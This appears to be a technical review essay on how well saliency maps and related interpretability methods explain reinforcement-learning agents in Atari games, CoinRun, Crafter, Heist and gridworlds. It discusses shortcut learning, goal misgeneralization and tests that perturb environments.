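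The test didn't measure whether the agent avoided enemies, since an agent could dodge them perfectly even if their saliency had nothing to do with distance. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) tested the behaviour in the same game. The enemies in Amidar move in fixed loops, as if reading their positions from a list. Moving an enemy has no lasting effect, because it jumps back to the next position on its list. The researchers therefore gave the enemies three other ways of moving: bouncing around the board by a simple rule, turning at random at each junction, and chasing the player on sight.

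They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first because it used its jumps, which let the player pass over enemies, at the start of the game. When the researchers disabled jumping as well, the agent died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual loops. Tosch and colleagues conclude that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

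This explains how an agent can appear to avoid danger without responding to it. If every enemy is in the same place at the same moment of each episode, a fixed sequence of moves is enough to avoid them all. The same could be true of the aircraft, since its no-fly zone never moves.

The aircraft's map passes the first check, because the zone's scores peak while the aircraft is beside it. But the perturbation maps of Amidar also passed that check, though only weakly, and then failed when the enemies moved.

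### Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

A map can also mark all the right objects and still leave people with the wrong explanation. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps for Pong agents that highlighted the ball and both paddles, which fits how a good player would watch the ball and aim it past the opponent. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and left it playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The agents could no longer return the ball, even though it was still visible.

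The built-in opponent in Pong moves up and down with the ball, and the correlation between their heights was 99.6 per cent over 100,000 frames. An agent can therefore find the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which may be a more reliable guide than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they had also built an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of named quantities. In one case, the agent chose a move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they removed the opponent from that agent's inputs and retrained it, it could play both versions of the game.

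Making the opponent invisible changes only the picture. The researchers also used a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so the two heights no longer match. Agents do worse in that version too, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports the same result.

The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which the agents did depend on. The mistake was to assume that they used the paddle for the same reason a person would. Tracking the paddle's brightness on the map over an episode would not have revealed this mistake, because the agents needed the paddle's position at the same moments when a person would be planning a shot.

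*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of test to more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, made by editing the console's memory. It focuses on changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard, such as stopping the cars in Freeway. In a comparison on 15 games, people scored higher on 13 after the change, while even the most robust standard agent lost more than half its performance on 10.

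The paper presents these losses as evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts. The comparison with people rules out the explanation that the new games are harder, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliarity, because a network may fail on a recoloured object even if it relied on the right object before. A loss shows that the agent depended on something the experimenter changed. Finding out how the agent used it takes a more specific test, such as the one in which the opponent stops moving.

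### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think saliency maps are more useful than it implies. In their paper, first released in November 2025 and since revised, they add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the totals over many frames, rather than drawing conclusions from single frames. They also compare groups of agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods, and check the result against the agents' behaviour.

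They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation and apply it twice. The first pass scores each unit in the last hidden layer by its contribution to the output, and they keep the units that make up 90 per cent of the total. The second pass traces each of these units back to the pixels. An object's score is

h(object) = average over frames of the sum over units of (unit's relevance × object's share of that unit)

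Suppose only two units matter in a frame, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball accounts for half of the first unit's relevance and a tenth of the second's. The ball's score for the frame is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Beylier and colleagues average these scores over 50 frames and call the result the agent's attention to the object.

Their curves show changes over training, not within an episode. Each point is an average over the same 50 frames, which the researchers collected from different agents and different moments of play. A rise in the curve for the ball therefore doesn't show whether the ball matters more early or late in a game.

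The totals also depend on object size. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's score was much higher even before any training. Comparing the ball's score with the paddle's is therefore risky, but comparing two agents' scores for the same ball in the same frames is much safer.

### Recoloured bricks

Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four methods: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. All the agents' attention soon shifted towards the ball and the paddle. For the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which estimate Q-values, it later shifted back towards the bricks. The bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of these agents' attention, compared with about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents.

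The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and compared each agent's reward with its normal reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

An agent whose score falls from its normal 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. Δr approached −1, or almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, with no measurable effect on any agent. QR-DQN agents normally scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents, roughly 400 points, so nobody could have predicted the difference from their normal scores.

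This is a good test of whether some agents rely on the bricks more than others, but it is less informative about why. The methods differ in many ways, and with only two kinds of agent, any difference could have caused both the attention to the bricks and the fragility. The researchers suspected that the cause was the store of past steps from which DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly learn, so they trained agents with stores of 100 to 1 million steps. Larger stores raised attention to the bricks from about 25 to 60 per cent, and DQN agents with small stores coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must also contribute.

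Recolouring the bricks changes their appearance but leaves them in place. It doesn't show whether an agent was using them to find a gap, to judge its progress, or for nothing useful. A network could fail simply because unfamiliar colours disturb signals that its other calculations depend on.

### A choice between two balls

The Pong experiment comes closer to testing a preference. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to the game and trained agents under different rewards. The first ball always followed the usual rules, with a point for getting it past the opponent and a penalty for missing it. In one version, the second ball was a distractor worth nothing. In the other, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it, and the ball passed through the opponent.

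Agents trained with the distractor attended most to the first ball, and agents trained with two rewarding balls attended most to the second. The researchers then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball that had received more attention. Three other saliency methods showed the same preference in attention, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

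Here, the agents had to give up one thing for another, which is necessary for testing a claim about priorities. But most of the result was predictable from the rewards alone. The distractor was worthless, and where both balls counted, every hit on the second earned an immediate reward, while the first earned one only when it got past the opponent. The more interesting finding is that agents trained with the distractor still sometimes went for it. No one would have expected this flaw from the rewards, but the agents' profiles had shown some remaining attention to the distractor.

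The test also compares averages. It shows which ball an agent generally prefers, but not whether its preference changes during a rally.

### Buttons that move

The third experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A screen shows a colour, and the arm has four seconds to press the button of the same colour. The network receives an image and readings of the arm's position and movement. Agents gave more attention to these readings than to the image. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, much as a person can type without looking at the keys.

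New agents trained on a version in which the buttons shifted by 10 centimetres at random. After 50 million steps, these agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't conclusive.

The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons. The researchers attribute this gap to the harder task. The gap also makes the attention result harder to interpret, because it means the result compares agents that had mastered their task with agents that mostly hadn't. Looking at the buttons more may be part of learning to find them, or it may be something agents do before they have learned the task.

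A more direct test would be to move the buttons and run the successful agents again without further training. If they pressed where the buttons used to be, that would show they had memorised the positions, whereas if they adjusted, the arm readings were helping them do something more flexible. This is the same kind of change as moving the enemies in Amidar.

### Why both papers can be right

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but not for explaining, while Beylier and colleagues call their profiles a promising way to diagnose agents. These conclusions are compatible because the papers test different claims. Atrey and colleagues test whether one agent's saliency for an object changes as an explanation based on a concept predicts. Beylier and colleagues test whether agents that differ in their average attention to an object also differ in how much they depend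 on it.

A simplified example shows why the second question is easier. Suppose the score for the bricks in a frame is the sum of the agent's reliance on them, a constant 15 points because they are large, and a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. One group of agents has a reliance of 45 and another has 5. In a single frame, the random amount could hide much of the difference. Averaging over 50 unrelated frames reduces its standard deviation to 20 / √50, or about 3 points. Subtracting one group's average from the other's then removes the 15 points for size and leaves a difference close to the true 40.

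But averaging can also remove variation that only looks random, such as a rise in an enemy's score whenever it comes close. Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that labelling objects can hide relations such as distances and speeds. The claims about Amidar's enemies and the aircraft both concern distances, and the Pong agents' shortcut involves a relation between the two paddles. A total for each object can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is using it to find the ball.

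In both papers' experiments, saliency maps generally did fairly well at showing that an object mattered to an agent, as with Amidar's score display and Breakout's bricks, but badly at showing what the agent used the object for or why its saliency changed from one step to the next. A claim that an agent's priorities shifted during an episode depends on knowing both what the agent used the object for and why its saliency changed.

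### The same design within an episode

Researchers could apply the design of Beylier and colleagues across the steps of an episode instead of across training, but they would lose its main safeguard, the fixed set of frames. Within an episode, saliency scores can change just because the picture looks different. For example, when an enemy is beside the player, some of the player's saliency may be counted as the enemy's. Beylier and colleagues suspect a similar error in some of their Pong maps, where saliency for a paddle near the top of the screen may have been counted towards the score display.

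A second group of agents could replace the safeguard. In Amidar, the researchers could train ten agents on the normal game and ten on a version in which enemies are harmless. They would then show both groups the same frames, 50 with an enemy close to the player and 50 with the enemy far away, taken from many episodes. The effects of the picture should be similar in both groups, but only one group has had any reason to fear enemies. The results might look like this:

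| Invented scores for the enemy | Far away | Close | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained with deadly enemies | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Agents trained with harmless enemies | 10% | 22% | 12 points |

Only 6 of the 18 points would then be due to the danger. Someone who saw just the first row would attribute all 18 to it. The comparison takes 2,000 maps, which is little computation for networks of this size, and the researchers could repeat it with a second saliency method.

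The researchers would also have to test behaviour at the same moments. For this they need enemies whose movement depends on where they are, instead of following a list, and agents trained with such enemies, so that a moved enemy isn't unfamiliar. They would move the enemy in each recorded frame, let the game continue, and record whether the agent changed direction and whether it survived. If the curve measures concern about enemies, moving one should change the agent's actions most where the curve is highest.

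To support a claim about priorities, the researchers would also need a conflict like the robot's choice between a short route and a safe one. At a junction in Amidar, one path could offer more points but lead past an enemy, while the other was safe but offered fewer. The researchers would vary the points both when the enemy's curve was high and when it was low.

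## CoinRun: hazards as bad news, the coin as good news, and an agent that ignored the coin

Researchers have tested what saliency maps suggest about hazards and the goal in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The claims about hazards mostly held up, but the obvious claim about the goal was wrong.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving hazards to reach a single coin at the far right. The episode ends when the agent touches a hazard, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and recreate any of them exactly.

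In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers trained an agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and built an interactive display of its value estimate, V. At each step, the network receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels, with two grey squares in the corner that encode the character's speed. It has no memory of earlier images. Because the coin is the only reward and the discount factor is 0.999, V is roughly the probability of completing the level, reduced a little for the time this takes. If the agent is certain to collect the coin in 100 steps, V is 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90 per cent.

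### Good news and bad news

The display scores the network's internal signals instead of the pixels. The team chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns. This layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly the network responds to one pattern at each place in the image. Many of these patterns are recognisable objects, such as coins and buzzsaws.

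To score each number in the layer, the team used integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. If a is the list of all the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network, which turns them into a value estimate, the score of activation i is

scoreᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

Each activation's score is the activation multiplied by its average gradient as all the activations are scaled together from zero to their actual values. The team approximated this average using ten points. The scores add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when every activation in the layer is zero.

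Averaging the gradient along a path solves the problem of flat gradients. Suppose the value estimate rises by 1 as a detector's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an activation of 2, the average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise.

A positive score means that the activation raised the estimate of success compared with a silent layer, and a negative score means that the activation lowered it. The team called these good news and bad news. If a coin adds 10 percentage points to the estimate and a buzzsaw subtracts 10, the two effects cancel out. A map of absolute values would show two equally bright patches, while the signed map shows which object raises the estimate and which lowers it.

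However, the score's sign reflects the total change in the estimate as the activation rises from zero, and Bilodeau and colleagues warned that this can differ from the effect of a small change. Suppose the estimate rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 0.5 as it goes from 1 to 2. At an activation of 2, the score is +0.5, even though a slightly stronger response would lower the estimate.

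Thirty-two channels are too many to follow on a screen, so the team applied non-negative matrix factorization to scores from a few thousand images. This method looks for a small number of combinations that can rebuild the data by addition alone. It can't handle negative numbers, so the team first separated the positive and negative scores. Most of the combinations consisted almost entirely of one channel. The team then looked at the image patches that activated each combination most strongly and named it by hand, using labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Each combination has its own colour in the display, so a viewer can follow it through an episode.

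These names are convenient but approximate. One detector responded to both buzzsaws and platforms, and the coin detector also responded to the corner square that shows the character moving right at full speed. The patches that activate a detector most strongly may poorly represent what it usually responds to.

### Reading a failed run

The trained agent failed fewer than 1 in 100 levels, and the team could usually find out why by stepping through the display. In one failure, the character is in the air when a moving enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw and completely hides it. The network has no memory of earlier images, so the agent moves too far to the right. The buzzsaw reappears too late for the character to avoid it.

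In another run, the agent presses "down" to delay a jump, which makes the character step off a box and onto an enemy. In a third, the platform where the character is about to land drops below the edge of the image. The team chose these cases by hand, and chance also contributed to many failures because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. Still, the explanations are specific enough to test, for example by replaying the first run without the enemy to see whether the character survives.

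The display also exposed mistakes that had no visible consequences. The team searched for steps at which things went much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. At one such step, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent and then dropped back, because the coin detector had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. At another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step because the buzzsaw detector had responded to the agent's own character, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the drop came from the character.

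Neither error affected the agent's behaviour. On a temporal map, the second would appear as a sudden response to a hazard, and a reader who didn't look at the image might think the agent was prioritising safety at that moment. The scores can also be erratic at such moments. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most detectors had large positive and negative scores at once, and the team had no good explanation for this.

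### Removing a detector

To test their interpretation of the hazards, the researchers edited the network so that it could no longer use a particular detector. If v is the list of channel weights that defines the detector, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any signal that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer. Since each detector was nearly a single channel, the effect was close to switching that channel off. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character.

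| Percentage of levels failed because of: | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw detector made deaths by buzzsaw 34 times as common and had almost no effect on other deaths. The second edit, which targeted left-moving enemies, was less selective, since the number of levels in which a right-moving enemy killed the character rose from about 12 to 97. But enemies turn around, so an enemy that the agent failed to notice on its way left may have hit the character on its way back.

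These edits are much stronger evidence than the display alone because they show that the policy uses the detectors. The team had found the detectors from their effect on the value estimate, and the policy could have relied on different signals even though the two outputs share every layer except the last. The agent avoids buzzsaws less well without the buzzsaw detector, so the label "bad news" matches its behavior toward them.

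The last row of the table shows that when buzzsaws were invisible, the agent died from them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit produced only about 39 per cent of the increase in deaths caused by making them invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half, but the team couldn't go further without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the display either missed or assigned to other objects, so a low score for the buzzsaw detector doesn't prove that the agent is ignoring buzzsaws.

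The edits also apply to whole episodes, so they don't show whether the agent depends more on the detector at steps where its score is strongly negative. A claim about changing priorities would need that evidence. The team could test this by switching off the detector for a few steps at a time, at moments with high and low scores, and comparing how often the character dies.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found a similar gap for the goal. Its agent looks for cheese in a maze, and 11 of the network's channels seem to track the cheese. The researchers edited these channels to steer the agent to a chosen square and measured its probability of taking the path there. The normalised probability, averaged over all squares, was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have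 other ways of finding it.

### Fewer levels, fewer readable detectors

The display worked well only for agents that had trained on many different levels. The team trained more agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's detectors were interpretable. A detector counted as interpretable if it responded consistently to the same kind of object and had sensible effects on the value estimate. The table averages the researchers' judgements over two agents for each number of levels.

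| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of the levels they had trained on, so their training scores did not reveal these differences. In the agent trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through the episode, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and the detectors responded to irrelevant background objects. A temporal map of that agent would show steady progress towards the goal, even though the network had learned little about which objects matter.

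The judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the detectors as interpretable and the other only 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the results illustrative, but these problems can't easily explain such a large overall rise.

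They propose that networks develop interpretable features only for things that vary enough in training. This matters for a newer study of the same game, Pandev's *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which made attention maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent and concluded that agents rewarded for curiosity attend to more of the image. The most curious agent's maps covered 37.6 per cent of the image, compared with 28.1 per cent for an ordinary deep Q-network. But each agent trained on only 10 levels, for 1 million steps, and Pandev didn't change the game to test the maps. With so few levels, the agents may well have memorised the backgrounds, in which case broader attention wouldn't mean better understanding.

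The proposal also points to a weakness in the 2020 display. The hazards appear in different places in every level, but the coin is always at the end, beside a wall, so the network did not need to distinguish the coin from its surroundings.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place instead of at the end. The agents still dodged hazards skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded.

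Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this behaviour in *CoinRun*. Their standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that only moves or jumps to the right at random. The difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

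The agents may not ignore the coin entirely, but its influence was weak. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the visible one slightly less often. When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and reports that agents could collect coins anywhere in a level if the coin's position had varied over the last fifth of each training level.

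Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that formed two hypotheses about the reward, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and asked a person which was correct. This agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, so the standard agent missed many coins that were reachable.

### What the maps showed about the coin

Langosco and colleagues used gradients to map the value estimates of their own agents. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin, and they occasionally highlighted enemies and buzzsaws. The signs of the scores made little sense (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so the researchers relied only on their size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but they couldn't use the maps to rule out some role for the coin.

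The researchers learned more from a simple comparison of the average value estimate with and without a coin in view, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

They then made the final wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, while its value estimate fell. If it had been trying to reach the place with the highest value estimate, it would have stopped at the wall. The value output had learned to associate success with the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. Even a perfect saliency map of the value estimate would therefore have been wrong about where the agent was going. The network computes both outputs from the same image, but it doesn't use the value estimate to choose an action.

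The same group also used the 2020 team's tools to study that team's agent on levels with a moved coin. The agent ignored the coin, as the group's own agents had. The display had shown the coin as good news on ordinary levels, but on the new levels the coin generally had no positive score, and no single detector responded to coins regardless of their surroundings.

One of the display's designers agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but pointed out several problems with the analysis of its detectors. The new levels came from a later version of CoinRun without the grey speed squares, so the images were unfamiliar in more ways than the researchers had intended. The researchers had also used the new levels both to find the detectors and to calculate the scores. The old coin detector might still have affected the value estimate, but too little for the method to select it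 again. If its score did fall, the detector may have responded less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may have made less use of its response. Finding the detectors on ordinary levels and then measuring their activations and scores on the new ones would help to separate these possibilities.

### Why the coin could score highly without being the aim

In ordinary levels, the coin and the final wall come into view at about the same time. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they appear. The display's designers describe two ways a network can achieve this, and the table adds a third.

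| Effect of the coin | Effect of the wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks are equally accurate in training, but the coin is good news in the first two and has no effect in the third. In the second, the wall is bad news even though it always accompanies success. The designers suspect that this kind of overlap explains some of the odd signs in their display, including a buzzsaw with positive and negative scores side by side. The aircraft's distance to its target and its y-coordinate overlap similarly.

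Moving the coin shows which of these estimates a network has learned. The value estimates that Langosco and colleagues measured are much like those in the third row.

However, even if the network had treated the coin as good news everywhere, a positive score wouldn't have shown that the agent was aiming for it. V predicts success. In an ordinary level, a visible coin means that the end is near and few hazards remain, so an accurate estimate should rise. This is true both for an agent that seeks coins and for one that runs to the right and hits the coin on its way, because both collect it in training.

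Removing the network's coin detector wouldn't necessarily have revealed whether the agent was seeking the coin or just running to the right, because an agent that runs to the right would still collect the coin in ordinary levels. The buzzsaw edit was informative because an agent that doesn't notice a buzzsaw usually behaves differently from one that notices it. To test the coin, researchers needed levels where seeking it and running to the right would take the agent to different places.

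People can't reliably guess which of several overlapping features an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89 per cent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did.

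The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, these predicted which object the agent chose more often. Agents also remained somewhat drawn to features of a goal from early training after they had trained on a different goal. An agent's preferences can therefore depend on tasks that no longer appear in its environment, and a saliency map of a current episode wouldn't reveal this.

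Sometimes researchers can see the problem in the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent (2026)* describes an agent trained in a small grid where the goal and the lava never move. Its policy is a readable decision tree, which shows that the agent solves the grid without having learned to look for the goal. The test was again to move the goal and the lava.

### When the value estimate does follow the rules

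An agent's value estimates can reflect more than which objects accompany success if training is varied enough. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a survival game with a new map in every episode. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected a diamond and made four versions of each, one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither.

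The version with both a diamond and a pickaxe had the highest value estimate in 95.61 per cent of cases. This is evidence that the network did not merely associate diamonds with reward. If it did, a diamond should raise the estimate whether or not the agent had a pickaxe. The evidence is especially convincing because extra possessions usually lower the estimate, as a full inventory means the agent has already earned most of the available rewards.

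An ordinary attribution can't express this rule well, because it has to divide the credit between the diamond and the pickaxe. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values assign half to each. Neither result shows that both inputs are necessary. Comparing all four versions does show this, and it takes only four runs of the network.

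Crafter also shows that a hazard isn't always bad news. The agent ended 69 per cent of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. Completing a task for the first time earns 1 point, and each gain or loss of health adds or subtracts 0.1. Once the agent has completed most of the tasks, it has little left to gain. Losing a unit of health and recovering it ten steps later is a net loss, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the recovery is worth only 0.09. Starving reduces health, but walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty.

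Just before the agent entered the lava, its value estimate was negative in about 72 per cent of cases, and in 99 per cent its food, water or energy had almost run out. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the agent stopped entering the lava and collected more diamonds. An agent's treatment of a hazard can therefore change during an episode while the rewards stay the same. Anyone who assumed lava was always a danger would misread the curve for lava when the agent's behaviour changed most.

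The clearest example of an agent changing targets comes from Heist, a maze game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in turn, open the matching locks and reach a gem. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, examines an agent with a small network modelled on the one from the 2020 CoinRun project. It tracks the network's activations over whole episodes. In one episode, one channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects, and regions of strongly negative activation marked the places it had not yet visited.

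The thesis tested this pattern by setting activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze. The agent then avoided those parts, although nothing blocked its way. In a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm, it always went to the arm left unchanged. These results are much better evidence of what the agent will do next than a map alone.

Adding a constant to every activation in a layer also changed the agent's target. The unmodified agent went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials, even with no locks in the maze. Adding 4.8 made it go for the green key in 94 per cent. But this can produce activations that never occur in normal play, so it may work differently from the agent's usual switch between keys. And, as with the robot arm, moving to the next stage of a fixed task isn't a change of priorities.

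### Causes that pass through the environment

Even a correct map of every step can miss the reason for an action. In the failed CoinRun run, a map made just before the collision could highlight the buzzsaw, which was visible again. But the character was in danger because of what the agent had done while the enemy covered the buzzsaw. The network has no memory, so the image with the buzzsaw covered affected later images through the character's position in the level.

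*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about CoinRun agents, makes this argument in general terms. If an agent presses a light switch, its action causes its later visual signals, although no connection inside the network leads from one to the other. For an earlier observation o₁ that affects a later action a₂ by way of an earlier action a₁, the chain rule gives

effect of o₁ on a₂ = (∂a₁/∂o₁) × (∂o₂/∂a₁) × (∂a₂/∂o₂)

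Maps of the two steps contain the first and last factors. They omit the middle one, the effect of the first action on the next observation, because it depends on the game. If the three factors are 0.2, 4 and 0.5, the earlier observation has an effect of 0.4 on the later action, twice its effect on the first action. Its score on a temporal map would still be only 0.2.

Most game programs aren't differentiable, so they don't provide the middle factor. The draft's solution is to train a second neural network to imitate CoinRun, connect it to the agent, and trace gradients back through both. In one example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at step 20, and the saliency map marks the buzzsaw in the images just before the jump.

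In another test described in the draft, whenever the agent's internal state moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, the researchers moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft doesn't yet include statistics for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown. The imitation of the game is also imperfect, because it has plain black backgrounds, always uses the agent's most likely action, and sometimes continues an episode after the agent has collected the coin. A gradient traced through it describes the imitation, which may differ from the game in a detail that matters.

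*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning (2022)* instead links copies of a causal model, one for each step, so that researchers can change a feature or an action at any step and follow the effect to the final action. The paper applies this method to Blackjack, among other tasks. The results are meaningful only if the causal model is correct.

Researchers can avoid both kinds of model in CoinRun by using the game itself, much as Kim and Park replaced one of the robot arm's inputs and let the episode continue. Researchers could recreate the failed level, remove the enemy just before it covers the buzzsaw, and run the agent many times from that point, with and without the enemy. The difference in the number of collisions would measure how much the hidden buzzsaw contributed to the failure, including every effect through the character's later positions.

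## Gridworlds and a taxi: an input's effect on the prediction, the action and the return

CoinRun has too many states to calculate exactly how much an input contributes to an agent's success. In a world of a few squares, researchers can list every state, count how often the agent visits each one, and work out what would happen if the agent couldn't see one of its inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) did this for several small tasks in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They found that Shapley values used to explain a value estimate can give a score to an input the agent doesn't need and none to one it does.

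### A Shapley value by hand

In game theory, Shapley values divide a result among the players who produced it. Suppose a parliament has two parties with 49 seats each and one with 2, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass it and none can pass it alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, whatever its size. In a saliency map, the players are the features and the result is an output such as V. The value for feature i is

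φᵢ = Σ w(C) × [v(C and i) − v(C)], with w(C) = |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(C) is the output when only the features in C are visible, |C| is the number of features in C, and n is the total number of features. The weight w(C) is the proportion of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in C come before i. With two features, each weight is ½.

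Beechey and colleagues apply this to a grid two squares wide and three high, where the top row is the goal. States 1 and 2 are the bottom squares, and states 3 and 4 are the squares above them. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. It sees its x and y coordinates, and its best action is always to go north. The Q-value of north is therefore 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row. The agent visits the four states equally often, so the calculation for state 1 is as follows.

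| Visible in state 1 | States the agent could be in | Average Q-value of north |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x only | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y only | 1, 2 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the average by 0.5 whether or not x is already visible, so y scores ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.5. Revealing x never changes the average, so x scores 0.

But the agent doesn't need y. It goes north whatever it sees, and its return from state 1 is 8 even if both coordinates are hidden. The score of −0.5 means only that an observer can infer from y that the agent is further from the goal than usual. One step later, in the middle row, the score for y is +0.5. On a temporal map, the curve for y would go from negative to positive in every episode, although the agent applies the same rule throughout.

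Some swing like this is unavoidable, because a feature's contributions to a value estimate always average zero over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove this in their 2025 framework, along with the same result for contributions to the probability of an action. If a feature's contribution is positive at some steps, it must be negative at others, in the same episode or a different one. A change of sign is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed.

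### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

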